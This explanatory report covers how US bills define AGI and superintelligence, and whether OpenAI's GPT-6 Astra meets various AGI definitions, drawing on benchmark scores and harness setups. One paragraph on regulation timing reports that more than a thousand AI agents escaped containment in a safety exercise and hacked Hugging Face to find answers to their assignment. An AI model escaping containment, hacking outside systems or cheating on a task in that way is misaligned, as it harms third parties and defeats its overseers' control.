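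A missing definition does limited harm when a law only tells officials to study something, but it would do much more if a company could be fined for getting the meaning wrong. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, separates these two purposes. It would require developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a testing programme or pay at least $1 million a day. It also defines "artificial superintelligence," but uses the term only to tell the Energy Department what to investigate and plan for.

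That definition requires a system to have, or be easily modified to have, three characteristics:

1. It can work autonomously for long periods towards broad objectives.
2. It can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across most domains or tasks."
3. It may be able to change itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control.

The second characteristic is close to Morris and colleagues' definition of AGI, so the bill's superintelligence is roughly AGI that is also autonomous and hard to control. But the bill, like ISO/IEC 22989, defines AI by "a given set of human-defined objectives." Read strictly, this definition excludes the kind of machine that the third characteristic seems to describe.

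The phrase is also out of date. The OECD's *What is AI?* explains that member countries removed "human-defined" from their definition of an AI system in 2023. A system's objectives can be implicit in its training data, and its engineers may not know them. The EU's AI Act follows the revised wording. Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time* (2026) warns that lawmakers often reuse legal definitions, with unintended consequences once officials enforce them, and this phrase is a good example.

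Reusing older definitions also affects whether physical tasks count. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a draft federal law from Rep. Obernolte's office, defines AI to include systems for tasks that need human-like "physical action." The wording goes back to a 2019 defence act, and section 1535 also adopts that act's definition of AI. American law can therefore treat physical work as a task for AI even though Rounds's definition of AGI leaves it out.

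In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), defines superintelligence as a system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks," or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

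The phrase "a broad range" brings the bill's definition close to ISO's broad reading, except that a system must match human performance rather than perform satisfactorily. The four academics in San Diego who think current language models have general intelligence could reasonably conclude that those models match people across a broad range of cognitive tasks. If a court agreed, the ban would cover products already in everyday use, and the bill's new federal agency would have to supervise their destruction.

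Sanders and Casar probably mean something more powerful. The announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, refers to "machines humans cannot control." The Associated Press report by Cappelletti (2026), *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, paraphrases the definition as a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability," which is a higher standard than matching it. Cappelletti gives the bill little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress, but its wording still undermines Toner's hope that "superintelligence" is distant enough to be a useful word.

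| Law or bill | Term | Range required | Closest ISO reading | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2604 | AGI | Most cognitive tasks | Between the two | A study |
| Section 1535 (enacted) | AGI | Not stated | Unclear, but apparently not the broad one | A study and a strategy |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Superintelligence | Most domains or tasks, with two further conditions | Between the two | Research and policy options |
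| Sanders and Casar's bill | Superintelligence | A broad range of domains or tasks, or the ability to disempower humanity | Broad, with a human standard | A ban |

### Easy to apply or closer to the danger

Suppose one company uses 2 × 10^26 operations to train a mediocre chatbot, and another uses 5 × 10^25 to train a model that is excellent at breaking into computers. A law that applies only above 10^26 operations would apply to the chatbot but not to the hacking model. A law based on capability could apply to the hacking model instead, but officials would first have to test both models, and the second company could dispute the results.

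A legal definition based on capability is harder to apply than one based on computing power, because a developer can estimate computing power before training but can't measure what a model does until it exists. Sanders and Casar would ban the development of superintelligence as well as its release, so a company could break the law before anyone knew that its model qualified. Their proposed pause on advanced AI would reduce this risk by stopping work earlier, but it would also stop models that would have been harmless.

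Regulating an AI system only once it goes on sale can be too late. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face to look for answers to their assignment. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026), some lawyers argue that a research exemption excludes such testing from the EU's AI Act. Better wording for "wide range of tasks" would not fix this, because the problem is when the law starts to apply.

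Evaluators can test for a specific capability without agreeing on what general intelligence is. One example is a model's ability to give expert-level help with a biological weapon. SB 53 includes such help in its definition of catastrophic risk if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage. But evaluators have to think of each danger in advance, whereas a limit on computing power also covers models whose dangers nobody has foreseen.

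The EU's combination of a numerical threshold and exceptions is a sensible compromise. It gives most companies a clear answer while letting the Commission designate a small but dangerous model. Companies below the threshold have less certainty as a result.

A law could instead take effect when a company announces that it has built AGI. AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* argues that such an announcement is "not an actionable event," because reaching AGI would not mark a sudden change in what AI systems can do or how they affect the world. Even if that argument is wrong, legislators have another reason to ignore such announcements, because a company could avoid regulation by not making one.

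## Judging a claim that AGI has arrived: GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." Three days later Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived." Neither man defined AGI. Whether they were right depends on which definition a reader applies and on how people tested the model.

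### What Brockman and Huang claimed

Brockman said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing." When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept."

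He was even vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, where he said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold." He was predicting what most people would think, and that prediction could come true even if Astra falls short of AGI.

Journalists filled in the missing definition of AGI in different ways. Franzen's *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (2026) connected the announcement to the charter's wording about economically valuable work. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) used OpenAI's other definition, systems that are generally smarter than humans. Readers of the two articles could reasonably think Brockman had made two different claims.

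His colleagues gave different answers too. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) reports that about a week earlier Sam Altman had said OpenAI was not quite at AGI, but would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. Around the same time, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the company was 80% of the way there. But there is no agreed point at which AGI is reached, so progress towards it can't be measured as a percentage.

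Huang said more bluntly that AGI had arrived. According to Fortune (2026), he credited training on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, after deleting an earlier post that gave the number as 300,000. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that he also promised 400,000 more chips on the same day that OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns.

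It was Huang's second such declaration of the year. The first time, he cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw, according to TechSpot. He was more specific in 2024, when, according to Huxiu's *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (2026), he said that AI might reach AGI within five years if AGI meant passing almost any exam written for humans. That claim would have been much easier to check, but he didn't repeat the definition in September.

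### How others responded

Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who had disputed Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim in 2023, answered Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes his objection that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and his description of the post as an attempted "takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat." Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. Huang does, since Nvidia sells AI chips, which is a reason to ask him for evidence but doesn't make him wrong.

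Marcus's first reaction to the model itself, quoted in a forum post by gleem in *On Progress Toward AGI*, was that multiple reports suggested "a genuine advance." He felt vindicated that Astra builds symbolic models of its surroundings, an approach he had recommended for nearly a decade.

The AGI Society, which has its own conference and journal, published a longer assessment, *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), on 10 September. It notes that no generally accepted test for AGI exists, then compares Astra with tests that researchers have proposed over the decades. Many of these tests had not been run on Astra, so the society used evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's conversation test and for the Lovelace Test, which asks whether a machine can create something its designers can't explain from the machine's design.

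That is probably safe for conversation, but a new model can be worse than its predecessor at some tasks. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis found declines in banking support, scientific programming and reasoning over long texts.

ARC Prize, whose ARC-AGI-3 test produced Astra's most famous score, was enthusiastic about the model but declined to call it AGI. When it launched the test, it had warned that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that ARC Prize's co-founder Mike Knoop sees invention as the main gap. Astra can work out the rules of an unfamiliar environment, but Knoop sees no evidence yet that it can come up with new concepts or research programmes. Goertzel similarly told Musser, after using Astra, that it lacked a creative spark and did only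 things he could do himself, though faster.

Two Australian academics were more sceptical in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). One of them, Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, said he would be amazed if Astra matched all human cognitive capabilities, and expected people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. One such failure would refute the claim under the strong reading of ISO/IEC 22989, but would hardly matter under the broad reading.

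Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney asked which humans a system must be smarter than, at what, and with which tools. She doesn't believe Astra is AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. Her questions are the right ones, but the lack of a stable definition supports only the weaker conclusion that we can't tell whether Astra is AGI.

According to Huxiu's article, the dispute would have stopped if AI had really crossed the threshold. That argument is no stronger than the opposite one on LessWrong, that disagreement shows AGI is near, because people who define AGI differently can keep disagreeing whatever the machine does.

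Forrester, a consultancy, concluded that AGI had arrived. It deserves some credit for using criteria it had published 13 months earlier. It defines AGI as software that can autonomously pursue goals "across domains" by learning skills, collaborating and building tools. But Astra qualified only for the first of four stages, "competent AGI," which requires a system to be effective within "a specific domain under close supervision." A system could reach that stage without being autonomous or general, though the definition seems to require both. Forrester also has a commercial interest in the claim, because it sells advice on how to prepare for the next stage.

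### The scores and their conditions

Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI's own launch page, although ARC Prize ran ARC-AGI-3 itself.

| Test | What Astra had to do | Score | Worth knowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Work out unfamiliar games without instructions | 62.7% or 99.9% | The higher score used software that keeps the model's reasoning between requests |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve very hard mathematics problems | 97.6% | GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model, scored 83.0% |
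| OSWorld 2.0 | Use ordinary computer programs | 72.6% | Includes credit for partly finished tasks |
| Agents' Last Exam | Complete complex professional tasks | 59.3% | Claude Opus 5 scored 55.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer difficult academic questions, with tools | 57.2% | Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0% |
| AutomationBench | Carry out office workflows | 41.4% | Sol scored 18.1% |

The 41.4% is hard to interpret without a human score. Astra is far behind experienced office staff if they complete 95% of the same workflows, but ahead of them if they complete 35%. OpenAI's table compares Astra only with other models, which helps someone choosing a product but doesn't show whether Astra outperforms people.

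OpenAI's table is also a problem for the view that AGI arrived with Astra in particular. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, Astra scored 61.2, Sol 60.9 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 65.7. If overall ability made Astra AGI, it is hard to see why Fable 5.1 wasn't AGI already. Astra stands out for specific abilities, especially hard mathematics, operating a computer and learning new games.

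Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's page and found that five figures had changed after the launch, The Next Web reports. Astra's listed hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%, while Fable 5.1's FrontierMath score went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points between runs. That is normal, but it means a lead of two or three points shows very little. Because the published figures can change, anyone quoting a score should record when they read it.

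In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it advertises as "a new standard for professional work" in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that the model was the first to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, and that users still complained of faults. The 100% run again used a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, the model scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

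### Is the candidate the model or the whole system?

The two September scores on ARC-AGI-3 came from the same model with different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that controls its input, tools and memory.

A language model keeps nothing from one request to the next unless software sends it back, which matters in a game of many moves. In ARC Prize's standard setup, Astra could write notes for itself and see them on later turns, but it lost any reasoning it hadn't written down. The other setup, the "Provider Adapter", uses features that OpenAI offers to developers to preserve the model's reasoning between requests, in a form ARC Prize can't read, and to condense the conversation when it grows long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both setups at six levels of reasoning effort.

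| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The setup affects the score much more than the effort does. With the adapter and no extra reasoning, Astra scored 34 points higher than it did at maximum effort without the adapter. OpenAI reports the highest score at any effort, so the 99.9% is the best of six results. The worst of the six was 96.7%, so this choice makes little difference.

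Many reports, including The Next Web's, compared the 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol had used the standard setup, so the fair comparison is with the 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

There is a good case for judging the whole system, including its memory and tools. People remember what they were thinking one move ago, so a test that erases a model's reasoning between moves puts it at an odd disadvantage. Bauschard adds that people rely on notebooks, calculators and each other, and doubts that a machine must give up its tools to qualify as AGI. ISO/IEC 22989 also defines AGI as a system. In the Stratechery interview, Brockman said that whether a system's memory is inside the model or in a file of notes is a detail, as long as the system learns and adapts.

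ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard setup. It also wants one minimal setup for every company's model, because otherwise a score partly measures the work of the engineers who built the harness. The Next Web reports that Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2% on the test, completed all the levels when it ran in a harness built by Nvidia. If a perfect score with a helpful harness were enough to qualify a model as AGI, Opus 5 would qualify too.

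It seems fair to count software that comes with the product and helps with every kind of task, but not software written for the test. The adapter counts by that rule, because OpenAI states that its settings don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3 and any developer can use them. But then every other test should use the same setup. Otherwise the claim could combine a game score from one configuration with an office score from another, even though no single system achieved both.

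The adapter also solves only part of the memory problem. It preserves reasoning within a game, but Forrester notes that the learning "dies with the run." A person who plays nine of these games in an afternoon can use what they learned in the first game when they play the ninth.

ARC Prize's comparison with people is more informative than either percentage. Before launching the test, ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games and calculated the median number of actions for each level among those who finished. With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize had wrongly expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after AI could solve the games.

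Astra was less cost-efficient. ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, so the $18,817 cost of the 99.9% run would have paid for about 1,470 human attempts. Cost doesn't matter under Chollet's definition, but it would count against Astra under one with a price limit, like the Forecasting Research Institute's.

### Borrowing another model's proof

Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a proof settling the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The problem asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. As the AGI Society explains, a more capable internal model found the proof and Astra helped formalise and verify it, so the proof is not direct evidence for Brockman's claim.

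Checking a proof is useful work, but it doesn't earn credit for the discovery. The proof is evidence that OpenAI had something more powerful than Astra, so it supports Brockman's remark about an "era" more than Huang's remark about Astra.

Someone might instead claim that OpenAI as a whole has AGI, spread over several models. The charter's plural "systems" might allow that, but most definitions don't. That is sensible, because one model's mathematics and another's office skills are only useful together if something can pass work between them and decide which to use. OpenAI could build such a combination, and ISO/IEC 22989 would treat it as one system with several components. Evaluators would then have to test the combined system itself.

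### Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks

When Marcus answered Huang, he referred to a list of ten tasks from a bet he made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage agreed that success at eight of the ten would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. They left out physical tasks, partly so that the bet wouldn't depend on advances in hardware. A panel of judges will decide the bet.

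| Task | Nearest evidence from Astra's launch |
|---|---|
| 1. Follow a new film, including the jokes and plot twists | None |
| 2. Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text | 96% to 100% on finding details in very long texts, which is a simpler skill |
| 3. Write obituaries of *New York Times* quality without inventing facts | A 4.2% hallucination rate on OpenAI's internal test |
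| 4. Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours | ARC-AGI-3, whose games are small and abstract |
| 5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Praise from Harvey, a legal AI company |
| 6. Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | 53% to 74% on several coding benchmarks |
| 7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books | None |
| 8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | None |
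| 9. Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | A proof that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart; the previous record was 240 |
| 10. Turn published proofs into a form a computer can check | Its work on the Navier–Stokes proof; the bet requires 20 out of 20 |

Marcus credits Astra with only one or two of the ten, according to 0dev's *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived*, a brief and not especially reliable summary. The fourth and tenth look like the best candidates, though Astra's results don't quite match the wording of either.

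A system that does eight of the ten tasks must manage at least one of tasks 7, 8 and 9, which all require work at the level of the world's best. Forrester complains that this is closer to superintelligence than to AGI, and very few people could do any of the three. But Marcus and Brundage wrote only that success would be strong evidence of generality, not that a system must succeed to be general. Failing their test therefore doesn't refute a claim of AGI, and Marcus's count of one or two is a weaker reply to Huang than it sounds.

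The bet is also lenient about preparation. Its terms rule out ten completely separate systems but allow developers to adapt a system to each task, using perhaps $1 million in computing and ten weeks of one person's work. Chollet would count that preparation against the system.

### Applying the definitions to Astra

"Untested" in this table means that nobody has published the evidence a verdict would need.

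| Definition | Verdict | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989, broad reading | Met | Astra does many unrelated tasks well enough to be useful |
| ISO/IEC 22989, strong reading, physical tasks included | Not met | Astra is software and can't carry a sofa |
| ISO/IEC 22989, strong reading, mental tasks only | Not met | Epoch AI's staff do work that Astra couldn't do acceptably |
| Google DeepMind's Level 1, "Emerging AGI" | Met | Chatbots had reached this level by 2023 |
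| Google DeepMind's Level 2, "Competent AGI," and above | Untested | Nobody has ranked Astra against skilled adults on most cognitive tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Untested | They have published no score for Astra |
| Chollet and ARC Prize | Untested | Astra learns one family of games efficiently, but the definition covers every skill people can learn |
| OpenAI's charter, all paid work | Not met | Jobs that people can do from home make up less than half of US jobs and wages |
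| OpenAI's charter, desk work only | Untested | Nobody has compared Astra with workers across most desk jobs |
| Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks | Untested | No panel has judged Astra on them |

For Huang to be right that AGI "arrived" with Astra, Astra must meet a definition that earlier models didn't. Astra meets two definitions, Level 1 and the broad reading, but chatbots had reached Level 1 three years earlier and arguably met the broad reading too. Someone who uses either definition should say that AGI arrived years ago, as Agüera y Arcas does.

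Under the strong reading, the verdict on mental tasks rests on Epoch AI's October test alone, but one clear failure is enough to reject the claim. The next version may do better, but that would not change the verdict on the model Huang named.

Astra has not been tested against some definitions, but the available evidence suggests how it would do on them. Hendrycks and colleagues require a score of 100%, and a system loses marks for inventing facts. Astra's hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis's knowledge test was 51%, down from 92% for the model before it, so full marks seem very unlikely. With Astra, OpenAI introduced the ability to keep searchable notes during long programming sessions, which might earn it some marks for long-term memory, where GPT-5 got none.

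Astra also seems to fall short of the charter's standard for desk work, though the evidence is less clear. An October 2026 EconoTimes article on Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores notes that OpenAI published no result for the model on GDPval, the company's own comparison of AI with professionals. Autonomy is another weakness, since GPT-6 can work alone for only 70 minutes if it must succeed 80% of the time, according to Huxiu. The limit rises to 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but few employers would call an assistant "highly autonomous" if it failed half of its day-long jobs.

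Whether Astra reaches Level 2 is harder to guess. It would surely beat the median mathematician at FrontierMath problems, but it seems to do worse than ordinary professionals at planning and carrying out a research project. The answer depends on which kind of task is more common on the list, and Google DeepMind hasn't published one.

GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't change any of these verdicts. Its perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 is a tenth of a percentage point higher than the earlier result, in games that GPT-6 Astra had already mastered. The new model still didn't meet Epoch's standard for employees on any of the tasks.

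### Checking the next claim

1. Copy the exact words and work out what they describe. "Astra is AGI," "OpenAI has AGI" and "we are in the AGI era" need different evidence, and no test could refute the last.
2. Find the speaker's definition. If there isn't one, choose one, say whose it is, and don't treat a definition that a journalist added as the speaker's own.
3. Apply the definition to the previous model. If that model passes too, nothing has just arrived.
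4. For each score, write down who ran the test, on what date, with what software around the model and whether unfinished work earned credit. Then look for the score that people get. If nobody has published one, the result can't show that the system matches or outperforms humans.
5. Cross out results that belong to a different model or a different setup, unless the definition allows several systems to count together.
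6. Look for the cheapest fact that would settle the matter. For a definition that requires every task, this is one clear failure. For one that requires most tasks or most work, it is a comparison with people across a wide sample, and a spectacular result on a single test is no substitute.
7. Record "untested" separately from "not met." A developer can turn the first into a yes by publishing a result it already has, while the second requires a better system.
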